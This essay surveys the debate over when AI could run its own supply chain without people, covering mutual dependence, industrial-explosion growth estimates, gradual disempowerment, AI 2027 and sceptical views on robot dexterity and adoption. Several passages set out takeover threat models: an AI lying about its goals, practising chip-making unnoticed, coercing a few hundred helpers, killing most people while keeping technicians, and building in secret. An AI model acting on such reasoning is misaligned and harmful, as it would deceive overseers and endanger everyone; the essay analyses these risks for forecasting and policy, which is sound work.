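AI Impacts makes the case for mutual dependence in reply to Yudkowsky, who warned that losing a conflict with a powerful AI might look like everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts argues that if that happened in anything like the present world, the AI would lose too. Parts of the electricity grid would break and nobody would replace them. The AI's processors would wear out within years, and the people who knew how to make new ones would be dead. Much of their knowledge isn't in any manual, because engineers learn it from one another on the job.

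AI Impacts accepts that a sufficiently capable AI might be able to work all this out for itself, but points out that it would be risking its future on skills it had never tested. Robots with good hands would help, but making a processor also takes skills that most people lack. The AI could practise beforehand, but people are much more likely to notice an AI making semiconductors or running its own power grid than one lying about its goals. It could also persuade or enslave the experts until it had learned their skills. That would require the cooperation of all the relevant people, who live in many countries, which looks harder than winning over a small group of its own choosing.

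AI Impacts also considers an AI that doesn't care about its own survival. A system without long-term goals might not care, but it would also have less reason to take power. AI Impacts doesn't rule out an AI that kills people at the expense of its own survival, since murder followed by suicide occurs among humans. One reader objected that the whole argument exaggerates the AI's difficulties because it makes no real attempt to solve them from the AI's side and so overlooks partial solutions.

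AI systems' practice at running machinery may also become harder to detect. If companies automate their chip factories and power plants, as Cotra expects, AI systems will get this practice through ordinary work that their owners encourage. Mutual dependence would then weaken without any AI doing anything suspicious. Even today, this dependence discourages an AI only from killing people it needs, so it could kill a great many others and still have technicians.

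### How many people the AI population depends on

Cotra suggests measuring AI's dependence on people by how many are needed to sustain the AI population. She guesses tens of millions at present, and Lee agrees. The figure is uncertain partly because it is unclear whom to count. A technician at a chip factory obviously counts, but so, arguably, do the people who provide the technician's food, housing and medical care.

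She thinks the risk of takeover depends a great deal on whether an AI would need a million people, ten thousand or fewer. The fewer it needed, the choosier it could be about its helpers. Out of a world population of about eight billion, 40 million people is one in every 200, a million is one in 8,000, ten thousand is one in 800,000, and one hundred is one in 80 million. The helpers would have to be in the right places and, for some jobs, have the right skills.

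An AI that needed a million essential workers would still depend on something like a society. The workers would probably be spread over many industries and countries, and they would have families to look after. If a tenth of them stopped work, 100,000 jobs would go undone. Forcing so many people to keep working would require police, officials and supply networks, and staffing these would take more people or a great many robots. The AI would have good reason to keep the wider economy functioning, and governments and trade unions would have many opportunities to interfere.

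Ten thousand people could work for a single company or live in one town. An AI could look for people who sympathised with it, or rely on a friendly government to supply workers. Outsiders might still persuade the workers to stop, but most of humanity would have lost any direct power over the AI. Only the ten thousand would have that power, and they might be well paid and have no wish to use it.

If an AI needed only a hundred people, it could keep them under guard, or they might be volunteers. Cotra says that once the number needed falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors becomes very important to takeover scenarios. An AI with those hundred people could kill everyone else without immediately destroying its own support, so the protection that AI Impacts describes would be largely gone before the AI was fully self-sufficient.

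How easily the AI could replace its workers also matters. If each of the hundred had a skill nobody else had, any one of them could halt an essential process by refusing to work or by dying. But if the work required no expertise, the AI could find someone else. Cotra asks Lee about an AI population that relies on a thousand unskilled people, each wearing a camera and an earpiece through which the AI directs them. Lee thinks such an arrangement could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

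Lee doesn't think a thousand people would be enough, however, and his first estimate is tens of millions. Cotra explains that she is imagining millions of robots, with a few thousand people doing the remaining jobs. Lee still disagrees, because those jobs would be scattered around the world. Someone has to climb a telephone pole to replace a cable, crawl under a building to connect another, or deal with an unexpected problem at a mine in Chile. A robot might do 99% of the work at each site, but a person would have to be there for the other 1%. He adds that if a thousand bodies were enough, the AI wouldn't need people for long, because it could use humanoid robots and keep repairing or replacing them, even if they broke down every week.

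Lee's point about geography is strong for an economy like the present one. But an AI population with few humans to support could abandon many industries, including most farming, clothing and entertainment, and concentrate on fewer mines and factories. This might bring the number well below what Lee's examples suggest. It is hard to say how far below, because chip making draws on so many other industries. Cotra would like someone to trace the whole supply chain, record which tasks people and robots do at each stage, and follow the number over time.

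The number could also fall suddenly if AI systems found a way to do without ordinary robots and factories. Cotra describes microscopic machines, similar to bacteria, that would copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Superintelligent systems might develop them by directing human or robotic laboratory work. The online essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* explains that the idea appeals because such machines could multiply quickly, out of sight and without human help, whereas people would probably notice a large robot industry and could attack it. The essay also acknowledges that many people doubt that either the machines or the superintelligence to design them is possible. It offers a slower alternative in which an AI secretly gains control of one country and builds ordinary robots there. Cotra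 thinks nobody can be confident that the microscopic route is very unlikely. Lee doesn't rule it out, but thinks it might require a new kind of technology that would take decades to develop.

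## The view that people will hand machines over willingly

People who hold this view expect companies and governments to build ordinary robots and put AI in charge of them because it would pay. An AI would then have no need for secret factories or microscopic machines. A factory owner who lets AI run the machines all night can produce more in the same building and lower prices, which competitors then have to match. This doesn't require the AI to have goals of its own or anyone to break the law.

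In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain why firms would hand over decisions as well as labour. An owner can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions make human workers more expensive, and AI has few comparable costs. As the systems get better at choosing investments and suppliers, a company that insists on close human oversight may become too slow to compete. States face similar pressure from rival states. Some rulers may also like that machines, as long as they stay under control, don't take bribes or build up power of their own.

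### Three stages of growth

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes how this could go as far as an "industrial explosion", runaway growth in which automated factories build more automated factories. Forethought, an Oxford research institute, published the note in May 2025 as rough work. Davidson and Hadshar expect the explosion to begin after AI has automated much of human thinking. Physical work would be automated later because it is more varied, data about it are expensive to collect, and a factory takes longer to build than an AI model takes to train.

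The process begins with AI-directed human labour, which requires no better robots. Workers wear phones with cameras and microphones, and an AI watches what they do and advises them in real time. It also plans the work of whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain in physical output by multiplying three factors:

2 (more productive workers) × 3 (better-run organisations) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12,

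which they round to about 10. The factor for workers comes from studies in which the best people at a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. The last factor assumes that many office workers move into manual work once AI does their old jobs.

This estimate is rough. A firm may be productive partly because it employs the best workers, so multiplying the two factors could count some of the gain twice. Slightly lower values of 1.5, 2 and 1.5 would give 4.5 instead of 12. A furnace already running at capacity also can't produce more steel, however good the advice. But even a much smaller gain would give companies a strong reason to let AI direct people. This could weaken workers' bargaining position because, as Davidson and Hadshar point out, workers may become easier to substitute for one another when an AI directs their movements.

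The next stage is fully autonomous robot factories, in which AI-directed machines do all the physical work, including making more machines. Many factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and together they could reproduce the whole system, though no single robot would copy itself. Humanoids would be useful at first, but more specialised machines would probably replace them.

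The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar think a self-reproducing system could double in about a year with today's physical technology, provided AI supplied plenty of cognitive labour. They assumed humanoids that get no human help and build their factories from scratch. In practice people would help and owners would convert existing factories, so Davidson and Hadshar expect early growth to be towards the faster end of their range. They also note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years when demand was high. They are more cautious in their appendix than in the main text, concluding that the first doublings would probably take "a few years", so the one-year figure is a rough guess at the scale.

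Growth would speed up if robots became cheaper as factories made more of them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled, with three as a middle value. Suppose that doubling takes a year at first and half as long after every three doublings. Thirteen doublings, enough to turn 100,000 humanoids into about 800 million, would then take

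3 × 1 + 3 × ½ + 3 × ¼ + 3 × ⅛ + 1 × 1/16 ≈ 5.7 years,

compared with 13 years at a constant pace.

The final stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines would build things faster than large ones can. Davidson and Hadshar expect energy to limit growth. If robots used 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and each needed 100 watts, as a human body does, there could be 100 trillion of them. Extending the cost trend that far gives a doubling time of a few days on cautious assumptions and less than a second on aggressive ones. The second figure is absurd, which is a good reason to give the method little weight. Davidson and Hadshar also point to fruit flies, whose populations can double in days, but concede that flies may be too simple to rebuild an industrial economy. One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that a solar-powered factory may take much longer to copy itself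 than the paper estimates.

### An estimate from production tables

Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) estimates a similar doubling time from government statistics. Binder is a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. He uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to calculate how fast an economy could grow if it could manufacture its own workers.

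An earlier and more technical post in his series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, gives the method. In symbols, it looks for the largest growth rate g that satisfies

(I − A − D)x = gBx.

x lists the output of each industry, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. For each dollar of yearly output, A gives the goods an industry uses up, D the equipment and buildings that wear out, and B the equipment and buildings it needs. The left side is the output that remains after running costs and replacements. The right side is the new equipment and buildings the economy needs to grow at rate g.

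In a made-up example, a single industry uses up 50 cents of goods and loses 5 cents to wear for each dollar of output, and needs 75 cents' worth of capital. That leaves 45 cents, so g is 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 0.6 a year, and the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ g, or about 14 months.

Using 2017 US data for 398 industries, Binder calculates a growth rate of 0.59 a year if factories run at the pace they could reach in an emergency, and 0.95 if they never stop. The doubling times are 1.2 years and nine months, respectively. If people consume part of the output rather than reinvesting it all, these rise to 2.2 and 1.2 years in his example.

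The calculation cautiously assumes that production methods don't improve, that new buildings take an average of six months to come into use, and that mining needs twice as much capital as it does now. But it also assumes that AI and robots can already do every job, that a robot body costs $30,000, and that the economy already consists mainly of heavy industry. If growth starts from today's economy instead, Binder expects overall production to take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

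A different kind of model gives slower but still very fast growth. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* cites work by the research group Epoch AI in which general-purpose robots costing less than $10,000 raise economic growth to 30% a year, which would double output about every 2.6 years.

Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. This seems right. Binder accepts in his technical post that economists who predict slow growth may be correct if full automation never arrives. The tables show what would follow if robots did all human work, but not whether anyone will build such robots.

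### When a robot pays for itself

An owner who is deciding whether to buy a robot can do a much simpler calculation. Binder supposes that a $30,000 robot works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour. It repays its price after

$30,000 ÷ $30 per hour = 1,000 hours,

which is about six weeks. If the robot does only a quarter as much work, it saves $7.50 an hour and takes 4,000 hours, or about 24 weeks.

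The example leaves out electricity, repairs, spare parts, installation, insurance, interest on loans and the wages of anyone who supervises the robot. It also leaves out the computing power that directs it, which Binder's technical post counts separately. On the other side, it leaves out holidays, benefits and management, which make a human worker cost more than the hourly wage. If C is the price of the robot, q its output as a share of a person's, w the hourly wage and m the hourly running cost, the payback time in hours is

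C ÷ (qw − m).

A running cost of $2.50 an hour would raise the payback time from 6 weeks to only about 6.5 for a robot that works as well as a person, but from 24 weeks to about 36 for the robot that does a quarter as much.

Binder mentions a child-sized humanoid that already sells for about $13,500, but his technical post puts the price of current humanoids in general in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. A $200,000 robot that does a quarter of a person's work would take about three years to pay for itself, even with no running costs, and it might not last that long. Many workplaces also have no work to do overnight. Still, a 24-week payback would be excellent for most equipment. If robots become cheap enough for that, owners will have good reason to buy them well before they work as well as people.

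### Handovers that are hard to undo together

A purchase like this is lawful, and the owner can reverse it. A warehouse that replaces its night shift with robots can switch them off and hire people again. It is less clear that people could reverse the change after thousands of companies and government departments had done the same for years.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people influence economies and states partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, boycotts and strikes, and partly because companies and governments need their work. AI could weaken both kinds of influence. A strike has little force if robots can do the strikers' jobs. Automated police and soldiers, unlike human ones, might obey any order.

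Reversing a handover also gets harder with time. Once people expect machines to take over a job, companies and workers have less reason to invest in the skills it requires, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". A warehouse could probably rehire its night shift after a month, but after 15 years it might find few people who knew the work. The building might have changed too. Binder expects robot factories to do away with workstations designed for people, for example by mounting tools directly on robotic arms, so a human worker might have no tools to use.

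A company that returned to human workers while its rivals kept using machines would have higher costs than they did, and a country that did the same would have less industry. So even if every owner could switch off their own machines, society might have no practical way to switch them all off. If robots ran the farms and power stations, they would no longer depend on people, and switching them all off would leave people without food and electricity.

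Kulveit and colleagues think the resulting loss of influence could be effectively irreversible. Their case is mostly theoretical. The closest real example they give is states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxes and can more easily ignore their citizens. Those states still have human rulers and soldiers, so the example supports the claim that governments may neglect people they don't need, but offers little evidence that humans would lose control of machines. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticizes scenarios of this kind for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI.

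### The robot economy in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a much faster handover. AI companies first automate their own research and develop superintelligent systems while most people's jobs are still much the same as today. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Kokotajlo says the companies would then at first pay millions of people to work in special economic zones, where AI would coach unskilled recruits through their phones. The companies would also buy or partner with car factories and convert them to make robots. Besides humanoids, they would want vehicles, mining and construction robots, and machine tools for further factories.

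AI 2027 bases the speed of this build-up on the Second World War, when American car factories switched to making aircraft, and guesses that superintelligent managers could do something similar about five times faster. Kokotajlo reasons that the best industrialists are much faster than ordinary managers, so humans don't seem to be close to any limit. This is thin evidence for a factor of five. Differences between managers show that planning matters, but some physical steps, such as waiting for concrete to set, take the same time however good the planning is.

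Converted car factories could make 100 million to a billion human-sized robots a year, according to 80,000 Hours. But Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* puts the current ceiling for humanoids at about 500,000 because precision gears are scarce.

In one of the scenario's two endings, the developers wrongly believe they have made their systems safe. People pay for and build robots, and the misaligned systems directing those robots later take over. Kokotajlo points out that robots would help with almost any aim, including making money, repairing roads, competing with China and taking over the world. An inspector therefore couldn't tell whether a system was safe just by seeing factories being built.

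Having many separate owners may also be less safe than it looks. Kokotajlo imagines one to five companies, each running a million copies of one to three leading models, so that about ten "minds" make almost all the decisions. Thousands of companies could buy their robots independently and still depend on the same few models. A fault in one model could then affect machines in many industries at once.

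The authors have revised their dates since publication. In a note added in November 2025, they explained that 2027 had been the most likely year for human-level AI and that they didn't know exactly when it would arrive. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that his median had moved to 2029. *AI 2027*'s follow-up proposal, "Plan A", calls for about a decade of slower, more open development under a deal with China. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo now gives the end of 2028 as his median for full automation of AI research, and thinks GDP might double every year even with a slowdown. Even his safer plan could therefore involve putting AI in charge of a lot of machinery. The AI Futures Project, which he runs, has reported faster progress in AI coding than it expected, but that is weak evidence about robots.

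### When people only slow production down

On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests measuring how far a handover has gone in any industry by asking what would happen to output if all the people were removed. In farming today, output would fall to zero, because tractors and harvesters can't run a farm by themselves. In Cotra's terms, an industry reaches "adequacy" when machines can produce at least something alone. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would increase productivity. Removing people already increases productivity in chess, if the goal is to win as many games as possible on a given budget.

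Cotra's most demanding milestone is supremacy in AI production, which covers chips, chip factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI systems. This goes well beyond bare self-sufficiency, to the point where people who tried to help would hinder the work. Because the work is so varied, she thinks AI would by then be better than humans at any physical task with a clear result, such as mining ore or launching a rocket. She expects every country to depend on a fully automated military at that point, and thinks AI systems could easily take over if they wanted to.

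This milestone would make human oversight harder to justify commercially. A supervisor who corrects a clumsy robot today may earn the company more than they are paid. Once people only slow production down, safety would be the only reason to pay a supervisor. Owners might still choose to do so, and governments could require it, since preventing one disaster in ten years may be worth a small loss of output every day. Cotra's forecast about militaries likewise depends on governments deciding not to keep people in them.

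### Owners, laws and bottlenecks

An obvious objection is that people control what they own. A company can change its robots' software, replace the supplier or cut the power, and its AI has no legal right to object. Kulveit and colleagues reply with an example from the researcher Beren Millidge. The English landed aristocracy was rich and powerful at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs as the economy grew. This shows that property doesn't guarantee lasting influence. However, the aristocrats lost power to other people, and they didn't lose control of their own estates.

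Control also depends on whether owners understand what their machines are doing. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to be too fast, extensive and complex for people to oversee closely. An owner who sees only production figures and profits can switch the robots off, but may not know when to. Even if owners keep control, most other people might not. Binder warns that a government with automated industry and armed forces would no longer need its citizens as taxpayers or soldiers. That would be dangerous, but some humans would still control the machines.

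Regulation could slow the handover. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and restricting what AI systems may own. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, because companies have more reason to get around a rule when it costs them more profit. Binder argues that one country's restrictions would push the factories elsewhere. If output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much as its rival. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might have an advantage in such a race.

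These replies show how difficult a permanent worldwide ban would be, but regulation could help without one. Kokotajlo expects lobbying, rules and slow adoption to delay the build-up "enormously", although his scenario still completes it in about a year. A longer delay would give people more time to test the machines and decide which ones should keep manual controls. Factories and power lines are also harder to hide than software, which would help inspectors.

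Physical growth might stall anyway. Binder calculates that if robots couldn't do one task in 20, production could still grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people freed from the other 19 could move to the remaining one. This assumes those people could learn the work and would be willing to move to wherever it was. The next section considers whether robots have the dexterity for most of these tasks. A reader of Binder's technical post thought chip production might be a bottleneck, since it is very complex and new capacity takes a long time to build. Binder doubts this because chips make up a small share of the capital the economy needs, but he says he hasn't studied the question in detail.

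Raw materials look like less of a problem in his figures. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even much higher mining costs would do little to slow growth. Oil would run short after the economy had grown severalfold, and switching to solar power, batteries and nuclear plants would make the doubling time closer to two years than one.

Demand might also run out. Another reader asked who would buy a car every other day, and argued that an economy under human control should grow only as fast as people want more things. Others replied that governments might keep building for an arms race, which has no natural limit. That is possible, but explosive growth would then depend on what governments decide to do with their factories.

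Slow growth would weaken the case for an industrial explosion more than it would weaken the worry about gradual handover. If the number of robots kept doubling every six years, 13 doublings would take 78 years instead of 13 years or less. People would have much longer to notice problems and change the rules. But most of the workers who knew how to do the jobs by hand would have retired by then, so preserving their skills would require training new people for work that machines already did.

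## The view that the physical world will hold AI back

Estimates of explosive growth usually assume that robots can already do every human job. Sceptics think such robots are decades away, however capable AI software becomes, but they point to different obstacles. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks robots' hands are not dexterous enough for the work. Lee, the journalist who debated Cotra, expects robots to be expensive to keep running and to leave awkward jobs for people. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous.

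### Hands without a sense of touch

Brooks has worked on AI and robots for 50 years, and his companies have sold thousands of factory robots with humanlike upper bodies. His current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he competes with humanoid makers for investment.

*Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (Brooks, 2025) describes two films from a laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, although she can still see the match and feel the forces in her muscles. She fumbles repeatedly, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some of them detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip.

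Robots have much cruder sensors than people do, and Brooks argues that training won't make up for this because nobody has the right data. AI systems learned to recognise speech and images partly because engineers had long known how to record both for human ears and eyes. There is no comparable way to record, store and replay touch. When Brooks wrote his essay, Figure and Tesla were training humanoids on videos of people working with their hands, which show where the fingers go but not how hard they press. Robots can also learn from people controlling them remotely, but these operators usually feel little or nothing of what the robot touches. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, guesses from published videos that this method is accurate to within 1 to 3 centimetres, which is enough for folding towels but not for picking up a match.

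One reader objected that the woman in the film had learned to handle matches using touch before she lost it. The test shows how much people rely on touch, but a machine might learn the same task from other signals. Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, reported a similar reply from people in the field. A car's camera can't do everything a human eye does, but laser scanners and radar help fill the gap, and infrared sensors might do the same for a robot's hand. Brooks told the reader that he was arguing only against training with ordinary cameras alone, though he thinks some of the sensors have to be in the skin that touches the object.

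Another reader pointed out that language models mastered language without experiencing the things that words describe, which people once thought impossible. Robots might likewise become dexterous by watching. But language models had the text of the internet to learn from, and the reader conceded that nobody has that much data on how people use their hands.

Cotra suspects that software limits robots more than hardware does, as she thinks it did with self-driving cars. Teleoperation partly tests this. If a person can do a job by controlling a robot's hands remotely, the hands are good enough and the robot needs better software. Failure is harder to interpret, because either the hands or the feedback to the operator may be inadequate. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks complains that humanoid companies use teleoperation in all their in-person demonstrations of handling tasks.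 This is a fair criticism of the companies' claims about autonomy, but the demonstrations that succeed support Cotra's view of the hardware.

Brooks predicts that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, although it may improve markedly. Some humanoid makers are cautious too. Brooks cites a December 2025 Wall Street Journal article in which an executive at Agility Robotics said the company was still working out how to make a humanoid do useful work.

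Lee's argument is mainly against humanoids that can take over any human job in an unchanged workplace. He is optimistic about specialised grippers, and notes that packaging companies have already chosen plastics that don't tear when suction cups lift them. He concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines for them, perhaps with bigger knobs. Robots might therefore need much less dexterity in a factory built for them than in a home.

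### The danger of a falling robot

Brooks's other objection to humanoids is that their legs are dangerous. Human tendons store energy during one step and return it in the next, but current humanoids are stiff and use powerful motors to correct their balance. If a correction fails, the robot falls with its legs still moving fast, and they can badly injure anyone they hit.

The danger increases steeply with size. If a robot's height, width and depth all grow by a factor s, its mass grows by s³, and so does the energy of its limbs at any given speed. A robot twice as tall therefore has

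2³ = 8 times the energy,

so someone who has safely stood next to a half-size humanoid shouldn't assume that a full-size one is safe. Brooks advises staying at least three metres away from a full-size robot when it is walking. Many makers are introducing lighter models, but these can't carry much or support an elderly person who needs help getting out of bed.

A commenter on the essay, apparently someone at Agility Robotics, replied that factories can keep humanoids in enclosed work areas, as they do with other industrial robots. The commenter considered two years a conservative estimate for an industrial humanoid that could safely leave its enclosure. Brooks answered that all timelines are conservative "until they are not".

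Even if Brooks is right about this, the danger of a robot falling on someone would mostly delay humanoids in homes, hospitals and shared workplaces. It wouldn't arise in a factory with no people in it. Safety rules may therefore push companies to separate robots from people, which would also leave fewer people in a position to notice what the robots were doing.

### Energy, wear and repair

Lee thinks humanoids are also more expensive to run than human bodies. He imagines a prototype that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repairs after a few days. A person can work for decades, and a cut finger heals by itself. Lee suggests humanoids may be like artificial birds. Aeroplanes are better than birds in some ways, but nobody is close to building a machine that can land on a branch and use as little energy as a bird.

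Lee's main example of how slowly a working machine can spread is Starship's pavement delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry meals at about four miles an hour. He watched them at George Mason University six years before the interview and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has since grown a lot, but the robots still aren't everywhere. The hardware worked and needed no major breakthrough, and he can't say exactly why the robots haven't spread further. He suspects that the company had to make them more reliable and easier to repair, that they still needed some human maintenance, and that the business wasn't very profitable.

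Starship is only one company, and delivering lunch is not very lucrative. Collier suggested that the financial incentive to automate a chip factory is much stronger. But the example shows that a robot can work well in one place for years without replacing people elsewhere.

Cotra asked Lee whether he would trust the trend if robots had bodies as good as human ones and production doubled every year. Lee agreed that costs tend to fall predictably as production grows, but he considers repair a separate problem, because a robot won't be economical if its elbow motor wears out every week and it has to go back to the factory.

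How much this matters depends on who does the repairs and how long they take. Suppose each robot works for a full week (168 hours) between breakdowns. If another robot can repair it in 8 hours, the robots spend about 5% of their working time on repairs. If a repair takes 80 hours, they spend nearly half. They would also need spare parts, which other machines would have to make. Frequent breakdowns might be tolerable if robots could repair one another quickly, but Brooks expects them to be bad at this kind of varied, fiddly work.

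Some robots already last a long time. Brooks says one of his company's legless Sawyer robots had run for 35,236 hours when its Oregon factory retired it in late 2025. A person working 2,000 hours a year would take more than 17 years to work that long. But Brooks also says nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. So wear is a better argument against humanlike robots than against automation generally.

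### What chip workers know

Lee thinks that if everyone who worked in the semiconductor industry disappeared but their machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details about particular machines, such as which settings prevent a certain fault, and much of this is the unwritten, or tacit, knowledge that AI Impacts also pointed to. An AI that had read every textbook would have the same difficulty.

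Cotra replies that AI companies will train their systems on this work because automating it would be profitable. They could use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and training reinforces those that work. Cotra also argues that future systems may be much better at learning unfamiliar tasks, so they could read the manuals, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

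Lee questioned how profitable this automation would be. A chip factory would save on wages, but it might not run much faster without its workers, and he assumed that machines already do most routine tasks. Cotra answered that the main gain would come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, can easily supply, and Collier pointed out that plans to make chips in America run into a shortage of trained workers. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable but wondered whether the real bottleneck was the difficulty of passing on Taiwanese expertise.

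If so, the shortage gives companies a reason to teach AI systems what the experts know, but also suggests that this knowledge is hard to teach. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI may have to learn it separately in each industry, and sometimes in each organisation, because companies may not want to share their data. Cotra's argument from profit is strongest for chip making itself and weaker for the thousands of suppliers of minor components, where automating any one job would earn little. She expects general-purpose robots to do those jobs.

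### The last one per cent

Lee says that for most tasks, a company can already buy a simpler robot that does 90% of the work and is cheaper, tougher and easier to repair than a humanoid. The robot doesn't need to walk, because a person can bring it a box of parts. Lee expects companies to keep automating this way until machines do 95% to 99% of a job, and to hire people for the rest. People and specialised robots would remain complements, each making the other more productive.

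The remaining work is hard to automate because it is so varied. A factory might need someone to clear a jam in the morning and replace a cable in the afternoon. If it has already automated 99 jobs out of 100, a machine for the last one saves only one more wage but may have to be more versatile than all the others. Self-driving taxis also still need people for odd jobs. Brooks describes an app through which Waymo, Google's robotaxi company, pays people about $20 for small tasks such as closing a door a passenger left open.

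Lee also thinks nobody can predict how long the last few per cent will take. He says Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and people found it very hard to estimate when it would reach 99.99%, which meant reducing failures from one case in 100 to one in 10,000.

Cotra expects automation of physical work to follow the pattern of mental work. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess with specialised methods. Conversation, coding and essay writing came later, at around the same time, because developers trained models on a very broad range of text. She thinks broad training could similarly produce robots that handle mining, construction and maintenance, including tasks new to them. She told 80,000 Hours that robotics was already advancing quickly, helped by large models, plenty of data and learning by imitation.

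Even if Lee is right, the last one per cent of tasks may do little to limit growth. By the reasoning Binder uses for one task in 20, an economy in which robots couldn't do one task in 100 could grow about 100-fold before it ran short of workers, provided people could move into the remaining jobs. Lee's argument gives stronger support to the claim that AI will still need people. Those people could stop work, but they wouldn't necessarily oversee anything. Someone who carries boxes to a robot may not know what it is making or which system controls it.

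### Slow adoption where mistakes are dangerous

Narayanan and Kapoor apply this kind of scepticism to AI in general. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products and getting organisations to use those products. Better methods can arrive suddenly, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects to take decades.

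They think adoption is slowest where errors could hurt people. They studied about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about individuals by predicting what will happen to them, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. More complex models are harder to test. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

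Machines that learn in the physical world face a further delay. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better than any human at chess after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but their mistakes on public roads can kill people, so developers could expand their trials only gradually, over more than two decades.

Organisations also have to change before they benefit from a new technology. Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of electricity, which barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Brooks similarly thinks a technology takes "essentially a human lifetime" to reshape the world economy.

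Cotra doubts that these obstacles would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the systems were capable enough. The industry is not heavily regulated, its companies like new technology, and they are already trying to automate their own research. If a supplier moved too slowly, an AI company could take over the supplier's work. Her reply is convincing for chip design but less so for power stations and mines, where accidents can kill people and governments control what gets built. An AI company that bought a mine would still need permits to expand it.

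Permits would be an even bigger problem for an AI that wanted to build in secret. Lee appears to have made this argument in a comment on his newsletter, Understanding AI, in reply to Karnofsky's idea of an AI headquarters that builds up military equipment. Local authorities would want to meet the chief executive and find out what a large factory was for. On a deserted island, the AI would first have to build ports and airports. Small hidden workshops could make many small arms but not the heavy equipment needed for a global war. This is a strong reply to the idea of secret construction, but it doesn't apply if companies build the factories openly and put AI in charge of them.

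### Two forecasts and what would change them

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree less about AI software than about how long it would take to build enough machines. According to Cotra, Lee has said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that AI will probably surpass the best human experts at all remote computer work in the early 2030s, and that it might run its own supply chain within a year or two after that. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years just to get from the first humanoid robot with all the abilities of a person to 100 million or more that are cheap and easy to repair.

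Past growth rates give some support to Lee's view. Brooks points out that the total number of SpaceX Falcon 9 launches grew by 38% a year for eight years, which he considers very fast for a complex technology. Cotra estimates that about 10,000 humanoid robots are currently made each year. At 38% annual growth, production would reach 100 million a year in about 29 years, compared with about 13 if it doubled annually. Self-sufficient AI might need far fewer robots, but nobody knows how many.

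Recent progress in AI software does little to settle the matter. The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026) reports that some of Cotra's January predictions about AI capabilities were starting to come true by March. This supports her expectations about software, but Lee's doubts are mainly about bodies and repairs. Narayanan and Kapoor, in a guide to their essay on the website AI as Normal Technology, thought it strange that people had moved towards their view after one disappointing model, GPT-5. By the same reasoning, one impressive model shouldn't count for much against their view.

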